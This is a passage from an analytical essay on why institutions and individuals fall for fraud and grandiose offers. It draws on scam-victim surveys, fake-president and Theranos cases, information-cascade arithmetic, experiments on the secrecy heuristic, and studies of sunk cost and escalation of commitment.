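Ten years later a much larger survey seemed to contradict the NASD result. DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019), in *Exposed to Scams*, questioned 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit organisation that collects consumer complaints. About 47 per cent had ignored the scam, 30 per cent had responded but lost no money, and 23 per cent had lost money. On a five-question financial quiz, the average score was 3.3 for those who ignored the scam, 3.0 for those who responded but lost no money, and 2.7 for those who lost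 money.

*New Fraud Research*, a press release from FINRA, the NASD's successor, announced that low financial literacy makes people more likely to be scammed. A single survey cannot establish that low literacy is the cause. People on low incomes also lost money more often, and scores on the literacy quiz may partly reflect poverty.

The two studies can be reconciled because they covered different frauds. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people in the 2019 survey had lost money to investment fraud. Most of the rest had dealt with fake technical support, invented tax debts, stolen passwords or online shops that never delivered. These frauds can reach anyone, whereas an investment fraudster needs someone with savings and an interest in investing. The lottery fraud victims in the NASD survey, who had fallen for the simpler kind of fraud, scored lower than any other group surveyed.

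They also made different comparisons. DeLiema and colleagues compared people who had all encountered a scam, so their figures show who gives in once a fraudster makes contact. The NASD researchers compared victims with the general public, many of whom may never have received an investment pitch. Both sets of figures could be right if knowledgeable people are more likely to receive a pitch but less likely to accept any given one.

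Finally, people can know a field well without knowing the particular scam being used on them. In the 2019 survey, only 9 per cent of people who had already heard of the scam lost money to it, compared with 34 per cent of people who had not. This is one reason to expect fraud-awareness training to help. It helps less when an institution is considering a new kind of device, because nobody has heard of that trick before. The Exeter psychologists similarly warned that an inventive new scam is likely to do unusually well against private victims.

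*Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* (Rand, McCrae and Martin, 2025) looked at confidence separately from knowledge, using a national sample of American investors to find out who shares the habits of known fraud victims. Investors who rated their knowledge higher than their test results justified were the most comfortable with high-risk decisions and placed the most trust in market regulation. Investors with real knowledge also had some of the same habits as victims. They traded even more often, held even more of their money in shares, and were less inclined than the overconfident group to check a financial professional's background. But sharing victims' habits doesn't mean an investor has lost money, and this section is concerned with losses.

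In *Confident you can detect financial fraud*, Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026) asked 1,004 American adults whether they would invest in an opportunity promising a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25 per cent a year for five years. No honest investment can promise that, yet 63 per cent said they definitely or probably would. Existing investors were more likely to say so than other people (72 per cent against 52 per cent), as were people earning over $100,000 compared with those earning under $50,000 (74 per cent against 58 per cent). Three-quarters of the investors were highly confident that they could spot a fraud.

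The question may be a poor measure of who falls for fraud. People earning over $100,000 failed it more often than those earning under $50,000, but 10 per cent of them reported losing money to fraud in the past year, against 19 per cent of the lower earners. Some respondents may have taken the question at face value, since anyone offered a truly guaranteed 25 per cent should say yes. A poll cannot distinguish them from people who would actually send a cheque.

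In findings FINRA released in October 2025, half of the 2,861 investors surveyed said yes to nearly the same question. Those with high investing knowledge were less likely to say yes (36 per cent) than those with low knowledge (49 per cent). Both figures are below the average, which suggests that investors with middling knowledge were the most likely to say yes.

Most of these surveys also depend on victims recognising and admitting what happened to them. The NASD researchers could measure how unreliable that is because they already knew that every victim on their list had lost money. Between 20 and 60 per cent admitted it, depending on how the researchers asked. Surveys that rely on people to identify themselves will therefore count many victims as non-victims, and these may be the people with the most professional pride to lose. People also can't always say why they were persuaded.

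### What fraudsters say to their targets

Recordings of fraudsters' calls avoid that problem. Before the NASD researchers surveyed anyone, AARP, the American organisation for older people, gave them about 650 tapes from law enforcement agencies. To make the tapes, investigators had taken over the phone lines of elderly people whom fraudsters called repeatedly, and had posed as those people. The researchers coded 128 full transcripts and counted 1,103 uses of persuasion tactics, an average of about 8.6 per call.

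The most common tactic was "phantom fixation", dangling the prospect of riches, with 248 uses. Scarcity came second with 168, and source credibility, which means claiming to represent a known and legitimate business, came third with 121. In investment pitches, the leading tactics were source credibility, phantom fixation and social consensus, which means pointing to other people who have already invested. Callers selling investments relied more on who else was involved and less on claims that the offer would run out.

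These are counts of the tactics fraudsters tried, so we can't tell from them which ones worked. The callers were also targeting people the police had already identified as fraud victims. As the researchers pointed out, home shopping channels use the same methods to sell bracelets, so a buyer who hears one can't conclude that the seller is a fraudster.

Stajano and Wilson reached a similar list by analysing the scams that Wilson and his colleagues had staged for television. One of their seven principles, the time principle, concerns decisions made under pressure, as in the death ray case. Under the distraction principle, people absorbed in what they want fail to notice anything else. Fraudsters also exploit victims' kindness by asking for help, and their dishonesty by involving them in something illegal so that going to the police becomes risky.

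The remaining three principles are the most useful for understanding institutions. The need and greed principle is that whoever knows what people want can manipulate them. The social compliance principle is that society trains people not to question authority. In one staged scam, a jeweller gratefully handed a necklace and cash to a fake policeman who said he needed them as evidence. The herd principle is that suspicious people relax when everyone around them seems to be taking the same risk. Stajano and Wilson illustrate it with three-card Monte, a street game in which players bet on the position of a card. Most of the players are accomplices, so a passer-by who thinks the game looks dodgy can still see other people winning.

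### Greed or need?

A love of money is a poor guide to who will be cheated, even though greed is the usual explanation for why people fall for enormous promises. AARP found that 60 per cent of known investment fraud victims counted acquiring money among life's most important achievements, compared with 41 per cent of investors in general. That difference gives the greed explanation some support, but four in ten victims did not hold this view.

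Need fits many cases better than greed. Stajano and Wilson deliberately pair the two, and argue that someone who is close to bankruptcy or needs major surgery may be hopeful rather than greedy when a stranger promises millions. In the NASD survey, 23 per cent of investment fraud victims had recently lost a job, against 9 per cent of non-victims, and 10 per cent had faced foreclosure, against 2 per cent. The survey did not establish whether these troubles came before the fraud, so the fraud could have caused some of them.

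The Exeter experiment tested the effect of a large prize more directly. The psychologists posted a mock prize letter to 10,000 people and varied the size of the prize, the official-looking markings and the wording meant to arouse excitement. Half of the recipients first saw a covering letter explaining the research. In this group, a large prize slightly raised the stated intention to respond, from 1.06 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 10. The other half saw the prize letter first and learned only afterwards that it was a study. In that group, the size of the prize made no overall difference.

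The second group's experience was more like opening a real scam, so people may overestimate how much a big prize would sway them. However, fewer than one in ten recipients returned the questionnaire, and none of them risked any money. The experiment also compared one prize with another, so it cannot show what happens when the promised gain is the survival of a company or a country.

"Greed" is usually the wrong word for an institution's motive. Elf badly needed the oil, and its managers would not have kept it for themselves. The CIA officials who believed in the hidden codes wanted to stop the next attack. Perón wanted industry for Argentina, but he also wanted the glory of providing it. A sponsor's ambition is closer to greed than an institution's need is, but both can lead to the same decisions for years before anyone has to separate them.

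An official who thinks that only greedy people are cheated will find no greed in himself and feel safe. Need is harder to notice as a weakness, since it looks like a good reason to act. A promoter who knows what someone needs also knows what to offer. One fraudster told the NASD researchers that he spent the first 15 minutes of every call to one victim praying with her, because he had learned that she left her decisions to God. A promoter can usually read a ministry's published strategy to find out what it lacks.

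### Orders from a fake president

An authority cue is a title, endorsement, introduction or official setting that makes a claim look checked when it has not been. The effect of such cues is hard to measure when the offer also promises a fortune. Fake-president fraud comes close to separating the effect of authority from that of greed. Someone poses as the head of a company and orders an employee to make an urgent, confidential payment. The employee expects to gain nothing, so greed cannot explain the payment.

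The losses can be very large. In January 2016 FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, disclosed a fraud of about €50 million in which criminals had emailed its finance department in the chief executive's name. The company later dismissed its finance chief and its chief executive. Around the same time, a gang in France posed as the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people for money to free hostages. On some video calls one of the gang wore a silicone mask of the minister and sat in a mock-up of his office. Most of their targets refused, but a few paid more than €50 million between them.

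A 2024 case at Arup, a British engineering firm, shows how people can accept apparent authority in place of independent verification. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of them AI-generated imitations, and afterwards sent about HK$200 million (roughly $25 million). The call overcame the employee's correct suspicion, even though it came from the same people as the message.

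Surface signs of authority have a less certain effect. DeLiema and colleagues found that people were more likely to lose money the more official the other side had seemed. But in the Exeter experiment, official markings alone did not make people more inclined to respond. Among recipients who saw the prize letter first and had never answered a scam, the markings lowered the average intention to respond from 1.34 to 0.84. Seals and reference numbers may now remind many people of junk mail.

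A personal endorsement is probably much stronger, and in offers of outsized power the endorser is often a real person of high standing. Antoine Pinay was a former prime minister when he supported the sniffer planes. The promoters didn't have to forge anything because they could borrow the reputation he had earned in a field unrelated to finding oil. Checking that such an endorser is genuine is easy but doesn't show whether the offer is sound, so it is more useful to ask what the endorser has personally tested.

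Stajano and Wilson argue that organisations often make this harder by giving their staff contradictory instructions. Employees who are expected to check orders must be allowed to challenge the people who give them, and an organisation that expects unquestioning obedience cannot fairly hold its staff liable for obeying a fraudster. A junior analyst who doubts a project that the minister has already praised is in the same position as the clerk who received the fake president's email.

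### Theranos and Walgreens

The blood-testing company Theranos shows how several well-resourced organisations can each rely on a check they assume another has made. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in California in 2003 and claimed that its small machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. In 2010 she approached Walgreens, one of the largest American pharmacy chains, which wanted to offer the tests in its shops. Walgreens eventually put $140 million into the partnership.

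Walgreens did try to check. According to *Bad Blood* (2018), by John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed Theranos, Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, who asked to see Theranos's laboratory and proposed comparing its results with a hospital's. Theranos refused, and Walgreens went ahead. When Hunter objected, an executive told him that Walgreens could not risk a rival chain, CVS, getting the deal and the technology turning out to be real. This fear of a rival would have justified buying almost anything.

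Walgreens could instead rely on other people's judgements. Staff at Johns Hopkins University reviewed material from Theranos and described the technology favourably in a short letter, but they had no machine to test and wrote that the letter was not an endorsement. Theranos also supplied reports with the logos of the drug companies Pfizer and Schering-Plough. Holmes later admitted in court that she had added the logos herself. Pfizer's reviewer had been unimpressed and had recommended against working with Theranos.

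The partnership with Walgreens then reassured investors, who could reasonably assume that a national pharmacy chain would have tested a machine before offering it to patients. The board also reassured them. It included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and two retired military commanders, General James Mattis and Admiral Gary Roughead, but very few people who knew how a medical laboratory works. The family of Betsy DeVos, the future education secretary, invested $100 million. Lisa Peterson, who handled the investment, testified at Holmes's trial that the family's office hired no outside experts to check the technology and feared losing its invitation to invest if it pushed too hard.

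So the investors relied on Walgreens, and Walgreens relied on drug companies and a university that had not endorsed the machine. Theranos was running most of its tests on ordinary commercial analysers. The comparison Hunter proposed would have cost very little compared with $140 million, and any backer could have made it a condition. Walgreens ended the partnership in 2016, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

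Theranos was a fraud, and the forged logos mattered, but most of the backers' reliance on one another did not depend on forgery. Walgreens really had signed a contract, and the famous directors really had joined the board. Those decisions provided almost no evidence that the technology worked.

### How sensible people follow each other into a mistake

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992 that this can happen even when everyone is honest and reasons correctly. In what they called an information cascade, people decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones decided but not the evidence they had.

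Suppose an offer is equally likely to be real or worthless, and each potential backer privately runs a check that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The first person has only their own check, so they follow it. If the second person's check agrees with the first decision, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied at one check each, and we assume they follow their own.

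If the first two people both backed the offer, the third can infer that both of their checks were favourable. The third person then backs it too, even if their own check is unfavourable, because it is outnumbered. The fourth person knows the third would have backed the offer either way, so they learn nothing from that choice. They are therefore in the same position as the third and make the same choice, as does everyone after them.

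Now suppose that the offer is worthless. The first two checks are both wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, and everyone then backs the offer. They are both right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, and everyone then declines. In the remaining 42 per cent of cases the two checks disagree and cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore:

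0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5 per cent

The result depends on what people do when the evidence is tied. In the 1992 paper they toss a coin. This raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 25 per cent, because a decision then reveals less about the check behind it.

Each person still does better by following the others, because someone who trusted only their own check would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. But the group does badly because it ignores nearly all of its evidence. If 21 people made the same checks and voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong about 2.6 per cent of the time. In a cascade, the error rate stays at 15.5 per cent whether 21 people join or 2,000.

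If the first two of ten backers started a cascade, the odds that the offer is real are only about 5.4 to 1, because the eight later backers add no evidence, however eminent they are. An outsider could easily assume that all ten checks came out favourable, which would put the odds at nearly 4,800 to 1.

Cascades are also fragile. Because the whole queue relies on only two checks, one unfavourable public result is enough to make the next person's own check count again. If Walgreens had insisted on Hunter's comparison and published the result, the famous names on the board would have mattered much less.

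The model leaves out a lot about real backers, who talk to each other, differ in skill, and have reputations and money at stake. In laboratory experiments, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) found that cascades formed in most of the rounds in which they could, so the basic mechanism can occur among real people. But the students drew coloured balls from urns, and they all knew how reliable each draw was.

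The most important assumption to question here is that the odds are even, because very few offers of outsized power are real. If 1 in 100 is real, a single favourable check of this quality raises the probability only to about 2.3 per cent, and a backer who wants better than even odds would decline. A cascade would therefore never start if everyone were sensible. It needs a few early backers who misjudge the odds or have some other reason to join, and later ones who mistake them for people who have checked. Elf's promoters had backers with another reason to join, who stood to recover their earlier advances if Elf signed.

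## What does a demand for secrecy do to an institution's judgement?

Secrecy makes information cascades worse. When a promoter swears each backer to silence, the next backer may learn that a former prime minister has joined but cannot ask him why and never hears from the people who declined.

Secrecy also does more direct damage. It makes a claim look better, keeps out the people who could refute it, stops one agency from warning another, and hides the failure afterwards. This can happen even when the promoter is honest.

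### Why secret information looks better

The secrecy heuristic is the tendency to judge information as better because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested for it in three experiments on American foreign policy.

In the first, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and judged whether the United States should support each of four foreign politicians, based on one favourable and one unfavourable fact about each. The psychologists told some of them that the unfavourable facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told the others the reverse. According to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press article on the research, average support on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.53 (mild opposition) when the unfavourable facts were secret and 3.01 (neutrality) when the favourable ones were.

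*Want your report to be read and believed?* (Roggeveen, 2013) describes the second experiment, in which 56 students at the University of Colorado read two real government papers from the 1990s on whether to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it. Each student saw both papers, but only one carried a stamp showing that it had once been secret. Students who thought the council's paper had been secret rated its quality 8 out of 11 on average, while those who thought it had always been public rated it 6.89.

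The third experiment used a 1978 council memo about selling jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the psychologists' finding that people who believed the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the council had acted more wisely in relying on it. This may be the most worrying result for an institution, since the secrecy label improved people's opinion of the decision as well as of the document.

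The effects are modest. Richey (2013), in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*, gives average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, a gap of about half a point on the 11-point scale. Secrecy alone would not persuade officials to buy a worthless machine. But a commenter on Schneier's post who had read the paper said the psychologists deliberately chose obscure topics because people already have opinions about familiar ones. Officials considering a new kind of device also have little other information to judge it by.

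Other commenters objected that the students were being sensible. Officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read what they write, and a secret report can draw on public sources as well as secret ones. Travers and his colleagues partly agree. The first of their explanations for the heuristic, as Richey lists them, is that secret information sometimes really is better, as with a share tip that is valuable only while few people know it.

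This defence works for a document that an official classified under a rule, but not when the promoter decides what is secret. Anyone can easily demand silence, so the buyer learns almost nothing about the quality of the claim from the demand.

### How the public reacts to secret policies

In later surveys, people tend to dislike secret policies, which seems at first to show the opposite. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) ran three experiments, each with 1,000 American adults. Participants read about two invented foreign crises, and the United States intervened openly in one and secretly in the other. They rated their approval of each intervention from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning how it had turned out.

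| Change in approval | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment (experts saw no advantage in secrecy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, before the outcome was known | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.89 |
| Secrecy, after the outcome was known | −0.16 | −0.29 | −0.55 |
| Success rather than failure | +1.20 | +1.21 | +1.19 |

Myrick concluded that Americans only weakly prefer openness and care far more about results. This doesn't contradict the secrecy heuristic, because Myrick asked whether people approved of a policy, while Travers and colleagues mostly asked whether the information was good. Someone can resent secrecy and still assume that insiders know something important.

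*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) found signs of that assumption in two nationally representative survey experiments on "quasi-secrecy", in which officials selectively reveal secrets. Messages from unnamed officials raised support for covert action more than messages from named ones, because people inferred that the policy was succeeding. A promoter who hints at results too sensitive to disclose invites the same inference.

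Secrecy can also make evidence less persuasive. Nyhan and student co-authors (2021) showed people official documents that refuted a conspiracy theory. Complete documents reduced belief in the theory, but versions with blacked-out passages had a smaller effect or none. These results would fit together if secrecy impresses people who get to see the secret and arouses suspicion in people who don't. Nobody has tested this directly, but if it is right, a sponsor who knows the secret and a sceptic who doesn't will disagree more the longer it is kept.

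Sharing a secret may also make the sponsor feel attached to the promoter. *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets* (Slepian and Greenaway, 2018) reports three studies, with more than 600 participants, which found that being confided in benefits a relationship but is also a burden. The studies looked at secrets between people who knew each other, so it is only a guess that a minister would feel the same about an inventor.

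### Do officials make the same mistake?

None of these experiments is good evidence about serving officials. The first two used online workers and students, although an expert interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Russia's Response to U.S. Aid* described the secrecy heuristic as a finding about intelligence analysts or policymakers.

Officials may be at least as susceptible. Pfaff and Miller (2021), in *From a Whisper to a Shout*, write that American intelligence agencies strongly prefer classified information to open sources, and that this sometimes makes their work less accurate. Both had long careers in intelligence, but they were arguing for more openness and did not measure the preference. Officials' status can also depend on their access to secrets, which gives them a reason to believe that secrets are worth having.

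On the other hand, officials, unlike most students, have seen secret reports turn out to be wrong. An article published by the CIA argues that open sources are often faster, better, clearer and cheaper than classified ones. Parsons's *The Utility of Secret Intelligence in Secret-Intelligence Resistant Political and Bureaucratic Cultures* describes government offices where staff doubt that secret intelligence is worth the trouble, partly because an analyst who uses it cannot show the work to managers who lack a clearance.

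I therefore expect the heuristic to affect many officials, but there is no good estimate of how much. The CIA's belief that Al Jazeera broadcasts contained hidden codes is consistent with this, but fear of another attack could explain it just as well.

### Losing the people who could refute the claim

Secrecy probably does more harm by keeping critics out than by impressing the people who are let in. Suppose an offer has one fatal flaw and each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of spotting it. A single reviewer misses it 70 per cent of the time. If reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 multiplied by itself once for each reviewer:

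two reviewers: 0.7² = 49 per cent

ten reviewers: 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3 per cent

A promoter who persuades an institution to use two reviewers instead of ten therefore raises the chance that no reviewer catches the flaw from about 3 per cent to about 49 per cent, without having to deceive anyone.

Thirty per cent is a realistic figure for at least one kind of review. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors per paper. *Keep calm and carry on* reports averages of 2.58 to 3.0 across the three papers, or roughly 29 to 33 per cent. These reviewers were reading papers rather than inspecting machines, and some errors were no doubt easier to spot than others.

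The calculation also assumes that one person's objection is enough to stop the purchase, but Kevin Hunter's objection to Theranos was not enough. It also assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if they all work for the same sponsor.

The sponsor may choose reviewers who already like the project, and the reviewers may all know what the sponsor hopes to hear. Even if they are honest and brave, they usually see only what the sponsor shows them. Suppose that half the time the sponsor leaves out the material that would reveal the flaw, perhaps because the promoter has called it too sensitive. The rest of the time, each reviewer has a 60 per cent chance of spotting the flaw. The average reviewer still has a 30 per cent chance of finding it, as before, but adding reviewers now helps very little.

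| Number of reviewers | Chance that all miss the flaw, if independent | Chance that all miss it, if one sponsor controls the material |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% |

If one reviewer would miss the flaw half the time and the others all share the same blind spots, a thousand reviewers would still miss it half the time. A minister who hears only that ten experts found nothing wrong can't tell whether they shared blind spots or judged independently.

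Good experimental evidence shows that it matters who picks and pays the reviewer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors chosen and paid by the plants systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In a two-year field experiment, the economists stopped some plants from choosing or directly paying their auditors. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. According to a Harvard Business School summary, the difference in falsely favourable reports was 80 per cent.

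The experiment changed several things at once, including checks on the auditors' work, so we can't tell how much of the effect was due to payment alone. A sponsor inside a ministry also differs from a polluting factory, since the sponsor may want to know whether the device works. Still, the Gujarat auditors reported wrong results even though they had the instruments to get the right ones.

Secrecy also excludes people whom nobody would have thought to invite. An article in Foreign Policy describes how Lawrence Wein, a Stanford business professor, and his student Manas Baveja analysed the fingerprint system that the United States used to screen foreign visitors in 2005. They calculated that it would catch a terrorist who had poor-quality fingerprints only about 53 per cent of the time, and that checking more than two fingers could raise this to about 95 per cent. The government later moved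 to ten fingers. A terrorist could also have read their paper, but if officials had kept the details of the system secret, two people at a business school could not have found the weakness.

The Iran-Contra affair of 1985 and 1986 showed how officials can exclude critics who have the highest clearances. President Ronald Reagan's White House staff secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon, and diverted some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. George Shultz, the secretary of state, who later joined Theranos's board, and Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, both opposed the sales, and the staff then told them very little.

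The Tower Commission, which Reagan appointed to investigate, found that he had not subjected the policy to the most critical review available to him, according to the extract in Macmillan's *Exploring American Histories*. The Los Angeles Times' *The Tower Commission Report* adds that the commission thought wider consultation might have prevented the crisis. But Reagan had heard Shultz's and Weinberger's objections and gone ahead anyway, so wider consultation might not have prevented it.

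### When one agency cannot warn another

The main go-between in the Iranian arms deals was Manucher Ghorbanifar, an exiled Iranian businessman. The CIA had circulated a notice in 1984 describing him as a fabricator. That warning was available to White House staff, who dealt with him anyway. By contrast, James Risen reports that the CIA apparently never told the Pentagon what it had learned about Dennis Montgomery's software.

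An agency is especially likely to keep a warning about a promoter to itself, because it can't easily explain its distrust without revealing that it once trusted them. Secrecy rules give it a respectable reason to keep quiet. The Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* reports the commission's conclusion that security policies encouraged agencies to classify too much and to divide up information excessively. The CIA knew by March 2000 that one of the future hijackers had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI did not start looking for him until late August 2001.

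Secrecy can hide dangers even within a single project, and even when the technology works. Richard Feynman, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, recalled that the army had not told workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, what they were making. A visiting colleague noticed them handling uranium solution in quantities that could eventually have started a chain reaction. The workers had no idea of the danger because the people who understood it were not allowed to explain it. Feynman went to Oak Ridge and insisted that the plant could not be safe unless the workers knew how the material behaved, and the army relented.

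### Hiding the failure

Once an offer has failed, the rules that kept it secret also protect the people who accepted it. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Potter Stewart warned that when officials classify everything, the system can be "manipulated by those intent on self-protection or self-promotion" (quoted in TIME). *Secrecy* (Harper's Magazine, 2011) similarly argues that secrecy shields badly conceived policies from public discussion and from oversight by Congress and the courts.

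Courts might correct this, but judges often accept the government's word about what is secret. In an interview published by the University of Chicago Law School, a legal scholar suggested that judges may also be subject to the secrecy heuristic, and assume that a classified document is accurate and deserves its classification. The leading American precedent gives some grounds for worry. After a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, the widows of three civilians on board sued and asked for the accident report. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report, though no judge had read it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no details of the secret equipment. A later court still declined to find that the government had lied, reasoning that officials could have worried about what the report revealed about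 the aircraft itself.

Even an official inquiry may come too late to uncover all the facts. The Tower Commission investigated Iran-Contra for three months but never established how much money was involved or where it all went, according to *A Stunning Indictment*, an article from the time.

Hiding a failure also affects later decisions. Officials who never hear about earlier offers will think failure is rarer than it is, and a colleague who was right to object cannot point to the result. Intelligence agencies reply that secrecy hides their successes too, and Pfaff and Miller complain that this makes the agencies' losses seem to mount up. That may well be true of how the public sees intelligence work. But the people who run a programme have much more reason to declassify a success than a failure, and Myrick's results suggest that the public would largely forgive the secrecy if the programme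 worked.

### When secrecy is reasonable

Many genuine offers of outsized power need secrecy. The atomic bomb was one, and publishing its design in 1943 would have helped Germany. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Argument for Open Source Intelligence Secrecy* quotes an intelligence scholar's remark that competitive edges "disappear if you give them away". The expert in The Cipher Brief also thinks classified sources are likely to be better on some subjects, such as weapons tests and leaders' decisions in closed countries.

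Private inventors have a similar problem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they have it and no longer need to pay. Inventors are sometimes right to fear theft. Robert Kearns, an American engineer, showed Ford his design for an intermittent windscreen wiper in the 1960s, and in 1990 a jury found that the company had infringed his patents.

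A demand for secrecy is weak evidence of deceit. If nine in ten honest weapons inventors and nine in ten frauds ask for it, the request does not change the odds that an inventor is a fraud. It matters more who the secrecy would keep out.

A project can be kept secret from rivals, journalists and the public and still face harsh criticism from insiders. In the spring of 1943 a committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the research plans at Los Alamos and recommended substantial changes, and the project stayed secret. The Tower Commission wanted something similar for covert action, and did not ask for such operations to become public. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tower group's recommendations*, the commission recommended that each administration set procedures for considering covert operations within a restricted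 group and follow those procedures strictly.

Serious review is impossible when secrecy excludes the qualified reviewers who could tell whether the claim is true, even those who have clearances and have promised to say nothing. Aldo Bonassoli imposed this kind of secrecy when he banned scientists from his demonstrations for Elf.

The distinction applies to a weapon, a trade secret or an unreleased AI model. It can be hard to draw when very few people understand the technology and most of them work for competitors. An inventor may then have a good reason to object to a particular reviewer. But the inventor is much less likely to have a good reason to object to every qualified person the buyer proposes, including the buyer's own staff.

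## Why do institutions keep going after the first failures?

Even an institution that keeps its critics out will see the device fail. Elf signed a second, larger contract for the sniffer planes after its first wells came up dry. Psychologists usually explain such decisions with two ideas that are easy to confuse.

A sunk cost is money, time or reputation already spent that no later decision can recover. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. Every project has sunk costs from its first day, so their presence alone doesn't prove escalation. Continuing a failing project doesn't prove it either, because someone may have a good reason to continue that has nothing to do with past spending.

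### The radar-evading plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked American students to imagine running an airline that was spending $10 million to develop a plane that radar could not detect. In the scenario, the project was 90 per cent complete when another firm started selling a plane that also evaded radar and was much faster and more economical. The students had to decide whether to spend the last 10 per cent of the budget. Other students heard the same news about the rival but had not yet started developing their own plane.

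| Version of the question | Students who would spend the money |
|---|---|
| You run the company, and the plane is 90% complete | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| You run the company, and an employee proposes a new $1 million plane | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| You run the company, and an employee proposes a new $10 million plane | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| You are judging another company, and its plane is 90% complete | 37 of 58 (64%) |
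| You are judging another company, and an employee proposes a new $1 million plane | 2 of 37 (5%) |

Past spending may not explain the whole gap between 85 and 17 per cent. Students with a nearly finished plane could complete a $10 million aircraft for a final $1 million, an option that students starting from scratch didn't have. Some may have been responding to how little work remained.

Two further groups estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Students who had already spent most of the money put it at 41 per cent on average, while those who had spent nothing put it at 34 per cent. This could matter more to an institution than the decision itself, because a minister may see only the estimate and not know that past spending has inflated it. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimates led people to continue or people raised their estimates to justify continuing.

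A field experiment avoided the problem of the nearly finished plane. Arkes and Blumer sold theatre season tickets at $15, $13 or $8, setting the price at random. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. The difference had faded by the second half of the season. The evidence is also weak, because the final sample had only 54 people and the result passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only because Arkes and Blumer had predicted its direction.

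Another question asked students to choose between a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip that they expected to enjoy more, having already paid for both. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip, which Arkes and Blumer attributed to its larger sunk cost. But when they described both trips as free prizes, 44 of 86 students still chose the $100 one, so many people may have assumed that a more expensive trip would be better. In a later round, about a third of students chose the more expensive trip whether or not they had studied economics, and one group had covered sunk costs in class that term.

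Arkes and Blumer think people continue mainly because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the money. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three of Arkes's later studies on this explanation and replicated two. A second explanation is that once someone has lost a lot, a further small loss hurts less and the chance of winning everything back becomes more attractive. Arkes and Blumer cite an old finding that long shots at the racetrack are most popular in the last race of the day.

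The sunk cost effect also appears when people have something real to lose. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for one that was plainly better. Twenty-three per cent kept the worse ticket. That is a minority, but one such person in a key post is enough for an institution to make the same mistake. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect. It was stronger for computing projects, where outsiders may find it harder to see how much work remains.

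### People who made the first decision

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, tested whether people put more into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves. In the study, 240 business students each played a finance executive at a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for development, and the other half learned that a predecessor had made the choice. Everyone then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

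Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million of the new money. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million. So the extra spending appeared only when students were responsible for the earlier choice and it had turned out badly.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined results from more than 35 years of research and found that sunk costs, personal responsibility and being close to completion all tended to increase escalation. The finding about completion supports the suspicion about the nearly finished plane.

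Later attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), analysed answers from 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation. People gave more to whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and the news meant a financial loss.

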